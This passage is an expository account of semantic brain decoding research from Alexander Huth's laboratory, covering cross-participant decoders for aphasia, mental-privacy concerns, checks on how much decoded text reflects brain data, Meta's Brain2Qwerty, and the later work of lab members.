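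Sixteen hours in a scanner is too much for most patients. People with aphasia, a disorder of language that often follows a stroke, may also have trouble understanding the stories. In February 2025, Tang and Huth published a method that avoids both problems in *Current Biology*. An earlier conference version, *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024), gives the design and the main numbers.

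They start with reference participants, who have heard 10 hours of stories and have good decoders. A new person, the goal participant, then hears or watches a much smaller set of material that the reference participants have also heard or watched. From these shared recordings the researchers fit a converter, which predicts each reference voxel $j$ from the goal participant's voxels $i$:

$$\hat{r}_j(t) = \sum_i c_{ij}\, g_i(t)$$

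Here $g_i(t)$ is the signal in the goal participant's voxel $i$, and regression finds the weights $c_{ij}$. When the goal participant hears something new, the converter uses their brain activity to estimate what the reference person's activity would have been. The reference person's decoder then turns that estimate into text.

The conference study had three participants, and each took a turn as the goal participant with the other two as references. Tang and Huth scored the output by how closely its meaning matched the real story's, then expressed the result in standard deviations above chance.

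| Data from the goal participant | Score above chance |
|---|---|
| 10 hours of stories, own decoder | 15.3 |
| 70 minutes of stories, converter | 9.2 |
| 70 minutes of silent films, converter | 8.3 |

With either kind of material, the converter reached more than half the score of a full personal decoder and did better than a personal decoder fitted to the same small amount of data. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* gives an example from the film version, in which the storyteller is a waitress at an ice cream parlour who does not know what she wants to do, only that it isn't this. The decoder's text begins "I was at a job I thought was boring" and goes on to mention taking orders.

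Surprisingly little was lost by using films. The researchers could decode a spoken story even though the goal participant had provided no language data. Huth's explanation, in Airhart (2025), *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, is that "what we're decoding isn't actually language" but something at a higher level that does not depend on how the story is presented. Yukiyasu Kamitani of Kyoto University, who was not involved in the research, drew much the same conclusion in Live Science. The result also fits the 2021 finding by Popham, Huth and others that the film map and the story map line up at the edge of the visual cortex.

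Tang and Huth also simulated the brain damage of people with aphasia by leaving out voxels from their analysis, and the decoder still produced usable text. All of their participants were healthy, though, and a stroke may change how the remaining tissue works, which this method cannot simulate. Tang has since begun studying this question in patients.

A decoder trained on many hours of one person's data is still clearly better. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) reports a similar result for a different kind of decoder. In its dataset of 13.5 hours from each of eight people, increasing the amount of data per person helped more than adding people.

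### Is long training still a safeguard?

The 2025 study weakens two protections that the training requirement seemed to offer in 2023. Training a language decoder took 16 hours of listening to stories, so nobody could go through it by accident, and anyone who did it presumably knew what it was for.

Training the decoder for a new person now takes about an hour, and that time may fall further. In *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, Tang and Huth (2026) used the same kind of alignment to draw semantic maps for a new person from 24 minutes of stories or 20 minutes of silent film. The study produced maps, not a decoder, and reports no decoded text, but the encoding model behind such a map is the part of the decoder that used to need the long training.

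The loss of informed consent matters more than the hours saved, because someone who watches cartoons in a scanner has no reason to suspect that the recording could help others decode speech. Tang and Huth themselves wrote in 2024 that mixing kinds of material can obscure the link between the data people give and what others can decode from them, and they called for new rights and regulations to protect mental privacy.

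A laboratory with an old scan of someone watching a known film could later show the same film to its reference participants and use their scans to fit the converter. This is an inference from how the method works, and none of the studies described here did it. The laboratory would also need a second scan of the person, made while they were thinking about whatever it wanted to know.

Resistance during decoding is therefore the stronger remaining protection, and Airhart reports that it still works with the improved system. The need for a scanner is another barrier, but one Huth hopes to remove. He told UT Austin News that the approach should transfer to functional near-infrared spectroscopy, a more portable method that also measures blood flow, but at lower resolution.

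Huth's remark that the decoder works above the level of language also points to an ethical difficulty. In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) compare decoders of meaning with implants that read the motor cortex. Motor signals for speech are strong mainly when a person is trying to speak, which is a sign that the person means to communicate. Signals for meaning are also active when someone watches a film, listens or thinks privately. The contrast is not absolute, because in a recent study they cite, researchers decoded private inner speech from the motor cortex. Sankaran and Chiong do not want to ban decoders of meaning, partly because some patients with damage to the motor cortex will need them.

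A brain recording could reveal more than a person has consented to have decoded. In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, Ienca (2026) distinguishes decoding thoughts from making statistical inferences about a person's traits and health risks. He proposes that decoding should depend on the person's intent, and that rules for inference should limit what others may use the data for. Such a limit would also suit the film recordings, because the danger lies in how they might be used later.

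### How much of the text comes from the brain?

A good language model can write fluent text without any brain data, so fluent output is weak evidence that a decoder's text came from the brain. Suvakovic and colleagues examined this problem in a two-part study in 2026.

In the first, they improved the Austin system by raising the number of voxels from 10,000 to 15,000 and using GPT-2, a larger successor of GPT-1, to propose the next words. On three held-out stories from one participant, the average METEOR score, which measures word overlap and gives some credit for near matches, rose from 0.134 to 0.149. That 11% gain is somewhat inflated because they chose the better of two settings for each story after seeing the results. With one setting for all three stories, the score was 0.144, a gain of about 7%.

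In the second part, they built a different system, fMRIFlamingo, which feeds brain data directly into Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model. It picked the correct next word from 100 options 43% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. The score stayed at about 43% when they replaced all the brain data with zeros, but fell to about zero when they instead removed the preceding text, because the language model had been predicting the next word from the earlier ones.

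This second result concerns fMRIFlamingo, not Huth's decoder. It may also be weak evidence about feeding brain data into language models in general, because fMRIFlamingo averaged its voxels in randomly assigned groups, which would blur much of the signal.

Huth's decoder has passed tests that its language model, GPT-1, would fail on its own. In the test with several speakers, the output followed the participant's attention even though the sound was the same each time. The output also got worse when participants did another task, or when the team used an encoding model trained on other people. However, these tests do not show how much of any given sentence comes from the brain, and the language model surely fills in many details, perhaps including the tiptoes at the window.

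Timing cues, like language models, can make decoding scores misleading. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) studied a widely used decoder that identifies heard words from magnetic recordings of the brain. It reached 22.3% accuracy with real brain data and 22.0% with artificial signals. The decoder received overlapping stretches of recording, one per word, and the overlaps revealed how long each word lasted. When they made it treat each word separately, accuracy fell to 9.5% with brain data and 5.8% without. The brain data did help, but far less than the original score suggested.

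### Meta's typed sentences

Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes sentences that people type. It uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical activity and tracks them much faster than fMRI can track blood oxygen. The first version identified 68% of typed letters, according to Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*.

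Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) presented the second version in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. Nine people, each recorded for 10 hours, typed 22,000 sentences, and the system got 39% of words wrong on average. For the best participant, half of the sentences had at most one wrong word. Accuracy kept rising with more data, as it did for the Austin encoding models.

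Brain2Qwerty also relies on a language model, but its results depend on the quality of the recording. It got 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% with electrodes on the scalp, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026).

Meta's Brain2Qwerty is much better than Huth's decoder at recovering exact words. It decodes what a person has chosen to type, so it is less of a threat to private thought. But it learns from people who can type, and The Next Web points out that fully paralysed patients cannot. Huth's decoder needs no movement and, since 2025, no language in the new person's training data. That makes it a better candidate for people with aphasia, but also harder to regulate.

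## Back at Berkeley: current research and where the laboratory's members went (2025–2026)

Huth moved his laboratory from Austin to Berkeley in summer 2025, according to the website of Jianing Mu, a doctoral student in neuroscience who moved with it. He was in the neuroscience and computer science departments in Austin and is now in neuroscience and statistics at Berkeley.

Sources differ on Huth's rank at Berkeley. He calls himself an assistant professor on his own website, while Gallant Lab's *Alexander Huth, PhD* lists him as "a Professor"; neither page is dated. His own title is the safer one because it is more specific, and people often use "professor" for anyone on a faculty. It is a little odd, though, because he had already reached associate professor, one rank higher, in Austin. UT Austin's *Alexander Huth*, also undated, lists him at that rank but is out of date, since he has left.

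### Why some moments of a story stick

Mu's doctoral work is about memory, and Huth supervises it jointly with Alison Preston, a memory researcher at UT Austin. People who hear a story remember some moments much better than others, and they do well at event boundaries, where one scene ends and the next begins. In a March 2025 conference poster, *Language models capture efficient information compression in human memory*, Mu, Huth and Preston proposed that listeners store a little of the story at regular intervals, whatever is happening in it. This is simpler than a common explanation, which is that listeners pick out surprising moments and store those.

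This "uniform sampling" can still produce uneven memory, because the parts of a story carry information about one another. If a narrator loses a key and later has to climb in through a window, remembering the window helps a listener recall the lost key. An unrelated remark about the weather is harder to recall because nothing else in the story hints at it.

Language models can put numbers on this, because they assign a probability to any stretch of text. In the standard terms of information theory, the surprise $S$ of a passage $x$, and the information $I$ that it shares with the rest of the story $r$, are

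$$S(x) = -\log_2 P(x \mid \text{earlier text}), \qquad I(x; r) = \log_2 \frac{P(x \mid r)}{P(x)}$$

Both are measured in bits. As an invented example, suppose the key passage and the weather passage each contain 60 bits. The key passage shares 25 of its bits with the rest of the story, and the weather passage shares 5. Sampling stores 15 bits of each passage. If the stored bits and the shared bits do not overlap, a listener who remembers the rest of the story can recover 40 bits about the key and only 20 about the weather.

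Mu and her co-authors tested the idea on 413 people, who listened to stories, marked where one event ended and another began, and retold each story aloud right after hearing it. The team used language models to measure how information was distributed through each story and to score the retellings. Across eight stories, uniform sampling predicted people's recall better than surprise did. Event boundaries were more memorable because they shared more information with the rest of the story, not because they were surprising.

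A preprint followed that summer. In a post on 1 August 2025, Huth wrote that a constant rate explains the data "much better" than a rate that changes with event boundaries or surprise. The sampling rate can also account for how much detail people give. When Mu and colleagues changed how a language model retrieved information from a story, it gave detailed retellings if it sampled often and retellings closer to the gist if it relied on existing knowledge.

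The experiment shows that a constant sampling rate is enough to explain recall. It used no brain recordings, so it doesn't show whether the brain samples at a constant rate. Language models supplied both the measure of the story and the score for the retelling, so a quirk in the models could make the two agree more than they should. People retold the stories straight away, and memory after a week may work differently.

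Mu and Huth have also studied memory in language models. In a 2024 paper with Mathis Pink, Mariya Toneva and others, they tested whether models can recall the order of events in a text. In a 2025 position paper, much the same group argued that AI agents working over long periods lack episodic memory, the memory of particular events.

### Thirty-five questions

In August 2025 Huth and his collaborators published a more compact version of their 2024 method for predicting brain activity from a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*). They started with 606 questions, each representing a theory about what some part of the brain responds to. Language models answered every question for each ten-word stretch of 20 hours of stories, and a regression that favours few features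 kept the 35 most useful questions.

Those 35 answers predicted brain responses 13.9% better than the 985-number word embedding from the 2016 atlas and 12.0% better than the internal features of LLaMA, a large language model from Meta. With only about 75 minutes of recordings per person, the lead over the best alternative grew to 43.4%, as expected for a model with so few weights to fit. The answers were both understandable and better at predicting, although researchers had seemed to face a choice between the two. The average correlation was still only 0.097, so most of the signal remains unexplained or is noise.

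To check the maps, the team wrote two hours of new stories in which each paragraph emphasised one question, and measured one person's responses. For 33 of the 35 questions, the response pattern correlated positively with the question's weights. The average correlation was 0.16 over the whole cortex and 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% of voxels, where eight questions were individually significant. The maps therefore have some predictive value, but the map for a single question may be unreliable.

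Singh and colleagues also asked researchers to predict how important each question would be. The ranking from the 12 who replied correlated only moderately with the actual one (0.31). They underrated questions about technical terms and cultural references, perhaps because no well-known theory assigns those to a place in the brain.

In electrode recordings, the model could often predict a response before the word in question had begun. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the model's features, which contain information about the preceding words. Such early prediction is therefore weak evidence that the brain predicts the next word.

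### Tuning speech models on brain scans

Most of the laboratory's encoding models take a neural network's features as they are and fit only the regression weights. Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *BrainWavLM*, finished in Austin in February 2025, adjusted the network too. They used WavLM, which learns from raw speech without transcripts, and trained it further to predict fMRI responses. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Toneva had done something similar in 2024 with the same recordings, updating every weight in the network. The Austin team instead left each weight matrix $W$ alone and learned a small correction to it:

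$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 numbers. $B$ is 768 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 768, which leaves 6,144 numbers to learn. With three such corrections in each of nine layers, the total is about 166,000, compared with 68 million in the part of the network that stays fixed. The final step from the network to the voxels adds another 8.5 to 9.9 million. Learning fewer numbers reduces the risk of fitting noise, which matters with fewer than 20 hours of recordings per person. The results were about as good as with the full update, and training was more stable.

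The tuned network predicted responses 12.5% better than the original on average across the cortex, but it did worse in early auditory cortex. Vattikonda and colleagues suspected that the auditory voxels, at most 3% of the total, had too little influence on the tuning because so many other voxels respond to meaning. Tuning on auditory cortex alone supported this, but the effect was small. The average gain there was 5.5%, compared with 4% when they tuned on all voxels.

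The tuned network had also picked up meaning. Its features became better at predicting a word's embedding and worse at predicting acoustic detail, although the team had given it no transcript. When the team tuned WavLM to predict LLaMA's features instead of brain responses, the gain was 11.1%, which is 1.4 percentage points lower. The team suggests that brain data may therefore contain more relevant meaning than LLaMA's features do. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and comes from only three people, and the test was to predict brain data, which favours a network tuned on brain data.

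A network tuned on one person improved predictions for the others by at least 7%, and tuning on either hemisphere improved predictions about equally for both. This is consistent with the balance between hemispheres in Huth's earlier maps, but neither the result nor the maps show that the two hemispheres have the same function.

A year later the group tried the tuned networks on electrocorticography (ECoG), a much faster kind of recording that uses electrodes surgeons place on the surface of a patient's brain. ECoG follows activity over milliseconds, but only in people who need the electrodes for medical reasons, and usually for a few days. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026) tested whether plentiful fMRI data could make up for the shortage of ECoG data. All three researchers came from Huth's laboratory, but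 by this time Antonello was at Columbia and Huth at Berkeley, while Vaidya was still in Austin.

They tuned WavLM on fMRI as before, froze it, and used its features to predict ECoG from nine other people who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. Predictions improved in every region they examined. fMRI readings taken every two seconds cannot capture changes faster than 0.25 Hz (one cycle every four seconds), yet predictions also improved well above that frequency. The power of the prediction error fell by 1.16% below 0.25 Hz and by 0.60% above it. These gains were small but grew with more fMRI data. As the number of stories used for tuning increased, predictions improved for 176 of the 219 electrodes that responded clearly to speech.

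The transfer can work even though fMRI is slow, because the network processes the speech at full speed. The scans only have to show which of the network's features matter to the brain. Vaidya and colleagues add that the ECoG signal they used is thought to be the closest electrical counterpart of the BOLD response.

Even when they halved the time resolution of the fMRI data, to one reading every four seconds, performance on ECoG did not measurably drop. They argue that this is because the fastest part of the fMRI signal is mostly noise. By their own figures, however, its signal-to-noise ratio is 0.114, not dramatically lower than the slower part's 0.155. More importantly, they did not test a network tuned on LLaMA's features. That tuning gave most of the gain in the 2025 study, so it might improve ECoG predictions too, without a scanner.

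### Tang's work on aphasia

Tang finished his PhD in Austin and is now a postdoctoral fellow with Huth and Maya Henry, who studies aphasia at UT Austin. He holds a National Research Service Award, a US government fellowship for research training. On his website, he describes his clinical aims only in general terms, as an interest in the "clinical applications and societal implications" of brain decoding. The page is undated, and the newest paper on it is the 2025 decoder study.

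Working with Henry's patients would let researchers test the decoder on real brain damage, which the 2025 study had to simulate, but success would be harder to measure. A useful device would have to work when a patient is trying to express a thought and cannot say it. Researchers may then have nothing to compare the decoder's text with, as they do when the patient listens to a story or watches a film.

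### Jain, Antonello and other former members

Jain defended a PhD in July 2023 and moved the next month to the University of California, San Francisco, as a postdoctoral researcher with the neurosurgeon Edward Chang. The project there models single human neurons with artificial neural networks. A conference accepted it for a talk in January 2024, which is the latest news on Jain's website. The site gives no results from the project.

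*Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, a paper from Chang's group that Jain did not co-write, gives an idea of the data. It describes recordings from 685 neurons at nine sites in the superior temporal gyrus, an area important for speech, while people listened to sentences. Individual neurons responded to many different speech sounds. Jain still uses neural networks to predict brain responses, as in Austin, but at a much finer scale, since one fMRI voxel in the Austin dataset contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. However, the probes reach only a few spots, while Huth's scans cover the whole cortex.

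Antonello had moved to Columbia University by February 2025 and works with Nima Mesgarani. Mesgarani's Neural Acoustic Processing Laboratory studies how the brain encodes speech and music, and builds systems for hearing devices that detect which sound a listener is attending to. Antonello still writes papers with Huth, including the ones on question answering and ECoG.

His work at Columbia addresses a weakness of the method he used in Austin. A language model's features mix vocabulary, grammar, meaning and reasoning, so a good prediction does not show which of them the brain shares. According to *Far from the Shallow*, a conference paper from October 2025, this mixture biases the usual analyses towards vocabulary and grammar. He, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Far from the Shallow*, with Antonello as third author, separate the levels by working with residuals. In outline, one predicts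 the more complex features from the simpler ones and keeps only the part that the prediction misses:

$$z_{\text{reasoning}} = z - \hat{z}(\text{vocabulary, grammar, meaning})$$

They then use the separated features to predict ECoG recordings. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, *Far from the Shallow*, the reasoning features had their own signature at about 350 to 400 milliseconds, which extended beyond the language areas into visual cortex. ECoG is fast enough to show this timing, which fMRI would blur. Some of what the "reasoning" features capture may have little to do with reasoning, because they are a residual, which contains everything the simpler features failed to predict.

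A second Columbia paper, *Quantifying Semantic Functional Specialization in the Brain Using Encoding Models of Natural Language* (Chen, Antonello and colleagues, 2025), looked for regions that respond strongly to a few topics and hardly at all to the rest. The researchers then used a language model to describe what each region's preferred topics have in common. The method found the known specialized regions and suggested new ones, and the patterns were consistent across people. In his first maps, from the 2012 film study, Huth had treated the classic areas as peaks in broad gradients. A measure like this could help show how sharp those peaks are.

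Other members have gone to universities and technology companies. An undated laboratory page from UT Austin, written after Jain's PhD and before Tang's, lists Lixiang Xu as a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech, Lauren Wagner as a doctoral student at UCLA and Akarsh Kumar as a doctoral student at MIT. By then, Kate Baumli had joined DeepMind and Shivangi Mahto had joined Apple. Amanda LeBel, who led the work on the public dataset, was already a doctoral student in neuroscience at Berkeley before Huth returned.
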